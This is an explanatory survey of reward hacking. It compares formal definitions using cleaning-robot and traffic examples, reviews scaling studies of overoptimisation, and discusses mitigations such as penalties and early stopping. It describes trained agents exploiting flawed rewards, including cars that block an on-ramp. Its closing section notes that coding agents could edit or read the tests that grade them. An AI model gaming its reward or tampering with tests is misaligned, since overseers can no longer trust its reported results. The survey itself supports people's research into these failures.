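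Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 2, 1.5 and 1, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The rule permits this, because the kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. But cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (2 to 1.5), even though its true value is lower (2 to 2.5). The designer has to compare sets of rooms, not just single rooms, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

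### When the robot can act at random

So far the robot has always cleaned a fixed set of rooms. Many trained policies instead choose their actions probabilistically, and allowing such policies makes the previously safe proxy [1, 1, 0] hackable.

A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time has an average proxy value of 0.5 and an average true value of 1.5. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, but the second does more cleaning.

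When the robot cleaned a fixed set of rooms, its proxy score could rise only by a whole room at a time, and gaining a room made up for losing the kitchen. A random policy can raise its proxy score by much less. For example, a robot that cleans the attic once in a hundred days and does nothing else scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the kitchen every day.

The other safe pair, with true values of [1, 1.5, 2] and proxy values of [1, 1, 1], also fails. Switching from cleaning the kitchen on 60 per cent of days to always cleaning the attic raises the proxy value from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the true value from 1.2 to 1.

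### Why almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that the robot example is typical. When an environment has finitely many states and actions and the available policies include all random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same value, so training on it achieves nothing. Equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward produces an equivalent function, and so does potential-based shaping.

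The reason is that value is linear. A policy's value is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so (with later visits discounted):

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. For the cleaning robot, these counts reduce to the probabilities that it cleans each room. Each policy is a point in a cube, with the three probabilities as its coordinates. The eight fixed policies are the corners, and the random policies are all the other points.

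A robot in the middle of the cube cleans each room half the time. If its chance of cleaning the attic rises by 0.1 and its chance of cleaning the kitchen falls by 0.2, its value under the proxy [1, 1, 0] rises by 0.1, while its true value falls by 0.1. The robots before and after this change are a hackable pair.

A change like this exists whenever the two lists of rewards, treated as arrows, point in different directions. If they point in exactly opposite directions, every change that improves one makes the other worse. Such a change is impossible only when they point the same way, as [1, 1, 1] and [2, 2, 2] do, or when one of them is [0, 0, 0]. The conflict doesn't show up at the corners of the cube because a robot restricted to them can't make small changes.

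The same reasoning covers longer tasks, with visit counts in place of the chances of cleaning each room. The argument needs only a small region of random policies in which every action's probability can rise or fall slightly. Because the formula is linear, two rewards that agree throughout such a region must agree everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the directions in which small changes to a policy improve each reward, and its proof also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

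Skalse and colleagues also give an argument without geometry, for policies that can choose a plan by lottery at the start and stick with it. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1, the same as a lottery that cleans all three rooms one time in three and nothing otherwise. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], cleaning only the kitchen has a value of 0, the same as never cleaning anything. A lottery halfway between the first lottery and never cleaning cleans everything one time in six. It scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy (0.33 to 0) but lower on true value (0.5 to 1). The same argument works for any policy whose position on the scale from worst to best differs between the two rewards. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable, every policy must therefore have the same position under both, which makes the rewards equivalent.

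Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for policies that come within any fixed margin of the best possible value, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. Hackable pairs therefore exist even among predictable policies and among policies good enough for competent training to produce. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and bedroom, for a proxy value of 2 under [1, 1, 0] and a true value of 2. Another cleans all three rooms 99 per cent of the time and skips the attic otherwise, for a proxy value of 1.99 and a true value of 2.99. Both score at or near the maximum on the proxy, and both are predictable. Switching from the second to the first gains 0.01 on the proxy but loses 0.99 in true value.

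With a finite list of policies, such as the eight fixed ones, useful unhackable proxies do exist. Skalse and colleagues claimed this for any finite list in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if the only choice is how often to clean the attic, a reward can only favour more cleaning, favour less or make no difference, so there is no useful proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor hackable. This minor correction does not affect the theorem about random policies.

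### A proxy that works until training optimises it

Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability far too strict, since almost no realistic proxy could satisfy it. They start from the fact that designers usually have some range of ordinary behaviour in mind and pick a proxy that tracks the goal within it. A reward model is similar, because it is trained on replies from a particular language model. They call the source of this ordinary behaviour the base policy, and use it to solve both problems with the obvious definition.

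To count as a proxy at all, a reward must have a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. With P for the proxy reward at one step and T for the true reward, the correlation is:

r = average of [(P − mean of P) / σ_P] × [(T − mean of T) / σ_T]

The averages are over the base policy's behaviour. σ_P and σ_T are standard deviations, which measure how much each reward varies. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when steps with an above-average proxy reward tend to have an above-average true reward.

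Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J_true(π) < J_true(base policy)

The proxy itself is hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy value falls below the base policy in this way. The base policy is the threshold because, if optimising the proxy gives a worse result, the designer might as well have kept the base policy.

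### Average speed and commute time

Their main example is a traffic simulator in which a small number of autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designers want to cut everyone's commute, so the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time. The proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, the autonomous cars follow a standard model of human driving, and higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes.

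The autonomous cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, where other cars join the highway. Cars already on the highway could then move freely, while those on the ramp stopped.

An example with invented numbers shows why blocking the ramp raised the reward. Suppose 80 cars are on the highway and 20 are on the ramp, all with ten kilometres to go. If everyone merges and drives at 50 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 50 and each journey takes 12 minutes, or 1,200 minutes in total. If the ramp is blocked, the 80 highway cars can drive at 100 while the other 20 stand still, so the average speed rises to 80. The highway cars now need only 480 minutes in total, but after an hour the cars on the ramp have waited 1,200 minutes, which brings the total to 1,680 before any of them has moved.

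Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's behavior gave almost no evidence that average speed could rise while commutes got longer. The correlation broke down only when training led the cars into situations that almost never occurred under the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in four other settings. The first was a simulation of pandemic policy, with a proxy that left out the political cost of lockdowns. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same kind of simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, and report that optimising this proxy kept restrictions high even when infections were low. The second was a simulation of insulin treatment, with a proxy that prioritised saving money. The third was a small grid world in which a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy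 also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. The fourth was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

| Setting | True reward, base policy | After optimising the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
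| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |

The trained policies' figures are medians over five training runs. Scales differ between settings, so figures can only be compared within a row. In every setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. In the traffic setting, the true reward was about 25 times as far below zero as under the base policy.

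These results show that the definition covers cases people already considered reward hacking. They are weaker evidence that it correctly separates reward hacking from other behaviour, because the researchers chose environments known for reward hacking and so tested few borderline cases. The RLHF result also depends on using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on that model directly because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

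### The same cases under both definitions

Both definitions cover the blocked on-ramp. Blocking the ramp scores better than ordinary driving on average speed but worse on commute time, so the two measures are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The trained cars also did worse than the base policy, as the other definition requires. The definitions give different results in three other cases.

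A reversed reward is as hackable as possible under the first definition, because it reverses every strict ranking. Under the second, it isn't a proxy, because its correlation is −1. The second definition fits ordinary usage better here, since accidentally adding a minus sign is a different kind of mistake from choosing a plausible measure that fails when optimized. The four informal conditions don't clearly exclude reversed rewards.

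The cleaning robot with the proxy [1, 0, 0], which rewards only the attic, can produce a mediocre but harmless result. Suppose the base policy cleans the attic on half of all days and never cleans the other rooms. The proxy and the true value are then both 1 on cleaning days and 0 on the rest, so they are perfectly correlated. Training on the proxy produces a robot that cleans the attic every day. Its true value rises from 0.5 to 1, out of a possible 3, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. The proxy is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

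The third case is a system that improves on the base policy while still exploiting a flaw. Suppose the autonomous cars learn to smooth out traffic jams but also hold cars on the ramp longer than is useful, because this raises the average speed. Their true reward is −1,500, better than the base policy's −2,280. Without the extra delays it would have been −1,000, at a slightly lower average speed. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not cover this case, because the true reward is still better than the base policy's. Skalse and colleagues' definition does, because the extra delays raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

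| Case | Skalse and colleagues: are the rewards hackable? | Laidlaw and colleagues: did reward hacking occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars block the on-ramp | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed reward | Yes | No, it was never a proxy |
| Robot cleans only the attic, but more often than before | Yes | No |
| Cars cut commutes but delay the ramp needlessly | Yes | No |

The first column is always "yes" because almost every imperfect reward is hackable once random policies are allowed, so the answer is of limited use to a designer.

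The definitions are much more similar when only two policies are available, the trained one and the base policy. The rewards are then hackable if the trained policy scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This is nearly Laidlaw and colleagues' definition without the requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply both definitions to two policies. Their method corrects a faulty reward by asking for comparisons between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy. Under idealised assumptions, including comparisons without errors, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward, so there is no reward hacking under either definition.

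### What hackability leaves out

When a pair of reward functions is hackable, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but training won't necessarily make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cite experiments in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings. They sensibly recommend validating policies trained on learned rewards before using them. But their statement that such rewards "cannot be safely optimized" goes further than the theorem, which gives no probability that any particular training run will go wrong.

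The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether the pair counts as hackable. It therefore treats a complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find it. Skalse and colleagues' example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple policies of this kind, because training might find one early, when the proxy still looks trustworthy, and then abandon it for a policy with a higher proxy score.

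The definition also ignores the size of a disagreement, so one over a speck of dust counts as much as one over a flooded kitchen. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs whose true values differ by less than some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which deals with inaccurate models of the environment, uses a version that requires both the true gap and the gap under the model to exceed the tolerance. Applied to rewards, that version could miss serious cases. The two nearly perfect robots differed by 0.99 in true value but by only 0.01 on the proxy, so with a tolerance of 0.1 on both, the loss of almost a whole room would not count as reward hacking.

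### What the base policy leaves open

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition classifies behaviour more usefully, but the result depends on the choice of base policy. Suppose the base policy for the robot that ends up cleaning only the attic had cleaned the bedroom and kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days. The proxy [1, 0, 0] would still correlate perfectly with the true reward, because only the attic varies. But the base policy's average true value would now be 2.5, so the same final behaviour, with a value of 1, would count as reward hacking.

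Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related criticism in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which is that the base policy can be chosen freely. If it is very good, another policy can do worse without doing any harm, and if it is very poor, almost any trained system would pass.

The correlation requirement is also loose. Any value above zero qualifies, so a reward with a correlation of 0.01 counts as a proxy, as does one with 0.95. A smaller problem is that, read literally, a policy "optimized for" the proxy could include one whose training failed and left it with a low score on both rewards. Marklund and colleagues fix this in their restatement of the definition by requiring the policy to score higher than the base policy on the proxy.

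Neither definition gives a scale of badness. In the traffic simulator, a true reward of −2,281 would count as reward hacking just as −57,380 does. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what happens if the world follows a very simple pattern unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, that might mean filling the world with random blocks where a player had built a city. An outcome with value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

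V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference between them. A robot that knocked over a vase would end up just below the baseline, which is harmful but not catastrophic. The scale measures only how bad the result is, so an agent could reach the same point through an ordinary accident, without exploiting its reward.

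## Does stronger optimisation make reward hacking inevitable?

Many researchers suspect that a strong enough optimiser will find a way to exploit any practical reward, though a hackable reward need not cause trouble in any particular training run. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a compressed version of what people want, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls it a "structural inevitability". If they are right, better training methods will make reward hacking worse, and designers can only delay it.

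The argument has four steps:

1. Every practical reward differs from the intended goal somewhere.
2. Stronger optimisation searches more behaviours.
3. The highest scores in a large search over-represent behaviours that the reward overrates.
4. True performance therefore falls eventually, as optimisation gets stronger.

### A rare flaw

Suppose a program tries behaviours at random and keeps whichever scores highest. Ordinary behaviours score between 0 and 10, spread evenly, and are worth exactly their score. Each try also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Doing so scores 50 but is worth nothing. The chance of finding the flaw within n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

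| Tries | Chance of finding the flaw | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 35.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 49.7 | 0.1 |

More searching helps at first because it finds better ordinary behaviours. But the true value peaks at 31 tries and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. A designer who tested the program with ten tries would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Across single random tries, the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.87, so the reward would look like a good proxy.

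The result holds only if exploiting the flaw scores more than any honest behaviour can. If exploiting it scored 8 instead of 50, a search of 5,000 tries would almost always find an ordinary behaviour scoring close to 10 and select that instead, so stronger optimisation would solve the problem. The search must also be able to produce behaviour that exploits the flaw.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, using neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents by the true reward.

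| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
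| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

Hacking appeared in five of the nine settings, and in four of those five it began abruptly. In the traffic simulator, small networks let the autonomous car merge by slowing the other vehicles slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. Extrapolating from tests of only the small networks would not have predicted this change.

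Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Five out of nine can't be generalised to other rewards, because the researchers designed the flaws. The count is also debatable. In the insulin setting, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the flawed one. The count could also be higher, because the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew, but did cause one when training went on for longer.

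The other Riverraid case is the best counterexample to the argument. The flawed reward favoured staying alive and not shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but across the sizes tested, more capable agents generally did better on both rewards.

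### Measuring the rise and fall

Pan and colleagues mostly varied the agent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead varied how hard they optimised a language model against a reward model. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

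The experiments used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, which resembles searching for a rare flaw in the proxy.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible reply x, let P(x) be its probability under the new policy and Q(x) its probability under the original one. Then:

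KL = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence between the new policy and the original is zero when they are identical and grows as the new policy favours replies that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

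best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α mainly describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly that gain turns into a loss. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies, and return to its starting level at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 replies and tested it on runs of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

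Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised hardly affected overoptimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters began with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

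That last result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks hack more. But the two teams studied very different tasks, and "stronger optimisation" can mean a larger network, longer training, more attempts or finer control, which may have different effects. Gao and colleagues also compared only two sizes. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

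The gold score also comes from a reward model, so the experiment measured the gap between two reward models. It did not measure the gap between what raters approve of and what benefits them, so it probably missed some of the damage that optimisation can do.

### What later studies changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for these methods, as judged by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

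Results on model size are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares Pan and colleagues' findings with a study of direct training methods in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, larger models also hacked less and benefited more from a better reward. The best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the improved reward, still hacked 11.9 per cent of the time. These results count against a simple rule that more capable models hack more, but they are consistent with the view that some hacking survives.

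Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. When data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. Designers can also use the formula to decide how far to optimise. The budget K should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

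However, the mathematics behind the formula only puts an upper limit on the gain, and doesn't show that stronger optimisation must eventually reduce the gain. For any KL budget, however large, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy whose optimised policy keeps a gain close to that limit. Limited data therefore restricts how much training can achieve, but whether performance then drops depends on how the proxy scores behaviours that its data barely covers.

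*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the result is weaker than that name suggests. Under fairly general conditions, as optimisation of a proxy increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It could therefore rise and then fall, or only rise.

### How often training reaches the bad region

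Almost every practical reward differs from its goal somewhere, though a reward for winning at Go is an exception. Such a difference doesn't by itself make reward hacking inevitable, because training also has to reach it, and the hackability theorem doesn't show that it will.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often optimising a proxy more strongly eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be carried over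 to language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised without the true reward falling.

The cleaning robot illustrates the paper's geometric explanation. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 2, while cleaning the kitchen wakes a baby and is worth −1. The designer forgets the baby and uses a proxy reward of 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, so its average true reward is 0.5.

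Training moves the robot in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so its chance of cleaning the attic rises twice as fast as its chance of cleaning the kitchen. The gain from cleaning the attic outweighs the harm to the baby, so the true value rises too. When the robot always cleans the attic, it cleans the kitchen 75 per cent of the time and the true value is 1.25. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot cleans the kitchen more often, and the true value falls to 1 by the time it always cleans both rooms.

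In general, training increases both the proxy reward and the true reward until it exhausts some improvement that they share. After that, further increases in the proxy may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller, which is why proxies closer to the true reward failed less often.

### When high scores are mostly error

A large search does tend to favour overrated behaviours, for the same reason that the highest mark in a large exam probably owes something to luck. That alone doesn't make true performance fall. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent random error, and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value then rises in a straight line with the score. The fraction of any extra score that is real equals:

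variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the error)

If the variances are equal, half of every extra point is real improvement. The score overstates the gain, but raising it always helps. Gao and colleagues' own curves did fall, so they concluded that there was another cause, probably that the reward model was scoring replies unlike any in its training data.

The answer depends mostly on how often the reward contains very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are uncommon but less rare. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough, selecting for ever higher scores can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. If the error has a much heavier tail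 than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and the expected true value falls back to what it would be without selection.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by two open-weight reward models. They tested tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring about those two models, but it is only indirect evidence about their errors. The researchers also doubt that real errors are independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors on a particular kind of answer.

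The case for inevitability is strongest when optimisation has no limit. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But the paper also proves a result, called "Goldilocks' Law", that under certain conditions even a proxy containing very little information can improve on the present situation if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough.

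"Inevitable" is too strong a word for any actual training run, because every run has limits. But if an optimiser can reach a behaviour that earns more reward than any honest one but serves the goal less well, enough optimisation will probably find it. Designers seldom know in advance whether such a behaviour exists or how much optimisation is enough to find it, so in practice they face nearly the same risk as if reward hacking were inevitable.

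### Repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is to correct the reward once an agent has exposed a gap between it and the goal. In the rare-flaw example, the designer could set the flaw's score to zero. If the next flaw turns up once in 100,000 tries, a search of 5,000 tries will find it only about 5 per cent of the time. The repair lets the agent search much longer before it is likely to find a flaw, but not indefinitely.

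Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process, using people's comparisons of runs from the trained policy with runs from a reference policy. They keep the designer's reward and train a network to add a correction to it. Training discourages any correction where the original reward already ranked two runs correctly. If the ranking was wrong, training favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, on the assumption that most exploits come from rewards that are too high.

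In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering settings, this method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch. It usually needed fewer comparisons, and it still worked when the reference policy acted at random. But the comparisons came from simulated people, who chose according to the true reward with some noise. In the insulin setting, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse again, as one would expect if the repair had left other flaws.

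Developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds.

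### Stopping early

A designer who can't fix the reward can limit how hard the system optimises it. In the rare-flaw example, it is best to stop after 31 tries, but the designer would need to know the true values to work that out.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs less information. The designer only has to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, with both treated as vectors. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall.

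For the robot and the baby, the angle is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or about 1.8. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of change while both rooms are improving, but by only 1 once the attic reaches its limit. That is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the best point, where the true value is 1.25.

In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops training early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including many on which further training would have raised the score. If there had been no baby and a clean kitchen had really been worth 1, the robot would have stopped at the same point unnecessarily. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the rule may not prevent the fall.

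### Staying close to a base policy

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model is a constant times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that models trained with and without this penalty had the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

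Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model could make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose the original model produces a certain string of nonsense once in a billion replies, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a million points. A policy that produces it once in 100,000 replies raises its average reward by 10, while its KL divergence is less than 0.0001. Almost all its replies are the same as before, so the penalty is tiny and the true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this always exist when rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, though training might not find them.

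Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) − 1 under the new policy. A policy that always uses the one-in-1,000 flaw has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. If the flaw were one in a million, the KL divergence would only double, to 13.8, but the chi-squared divergence would rise to 999,999. A policy therefore needs much more reward to offset the chi-squared penalty for relying on something the base policy almost never does.

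The other change is to compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as which actions they choose there. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions at every step, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range.

With both changes, they prove a lower limit on the improvement over the base policy. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and the formula measures each gain in standard deviations:

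true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]

In the rare-flaw example, choosing the best of ten tries raises the score by about 1.4 standard deviations, and the subtracted term is about 1.0, so the formula guarantees that true value rises by at least 0.4 standard deviations, or 1.2 points. It actually rises by 4 points. Always using the flaw raises the score by 14 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is 15.5, so the formula no longer guarantees any increase in true value.

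| Setting | True reward, base policy | With a KL penalty on actions | With a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapses that occurred without a penalty, except that the KL penalty still led to a slight loss in the insulin setting. The chi-squared penalty did better in every setting. For a chatbot giving single replies, comparing situations adds nothing, so the two penalties in the RLHF row differ only in the choice of divergence. However, the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength or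 estimate it from the correlation. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to.

### Distrusting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to discount high scores that are likely to be errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and also collects ratings from three simulated annotators. The agent then ranks actions by:

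estimated value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the disagreement among the estimates and the disagreement among the annotators, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. With λ = 1, an action with an estimated value of 50 and an uncertainty of 9 scores 5, so the agent prefers a reliable action worth 8.

In a small grid world with three traps that gave misleading rewards, an ordinary agent entered the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 runs. Singha's agent entered them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.2 compared with about 166. Much of the lost reward came from the traps and was worthless. But reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent may also have avoided much of the task.

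*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a policy against a set of plausible rewards instead of one. Each reward in the set correlates well enough with the true one, and a trick that works on only a few of them earns little.

Singha's method assumes that the estimates disagree where the reward is wrong. That is reasonable when the errors come from a lack of data, but some flaws produce no disagreement. Five estimates trained on video from the toy robot's ceiling camera would all give full marks for pushing the toys under the sofa, and so would annotators watching the same video.

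## Reward hacking by language models and AI agents

A language model that writes software often works in the same folder as the tests that grade it, so it may be able to read the tests, edit them or find the answers they expect. This can give it more ways to hack its reward than the toy robot had, since the robot could fool its camera only by keeping toys out of view.

Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that a coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software called a harness. The model's reply may contain a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model replies without a command.

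Many training tasks for these agents come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. Developers take a copy of the project from just before the fix, give the agent a description of the bug, and score its work with tests that fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The scoring needs no human judgement, so developers can do it on a large scale.

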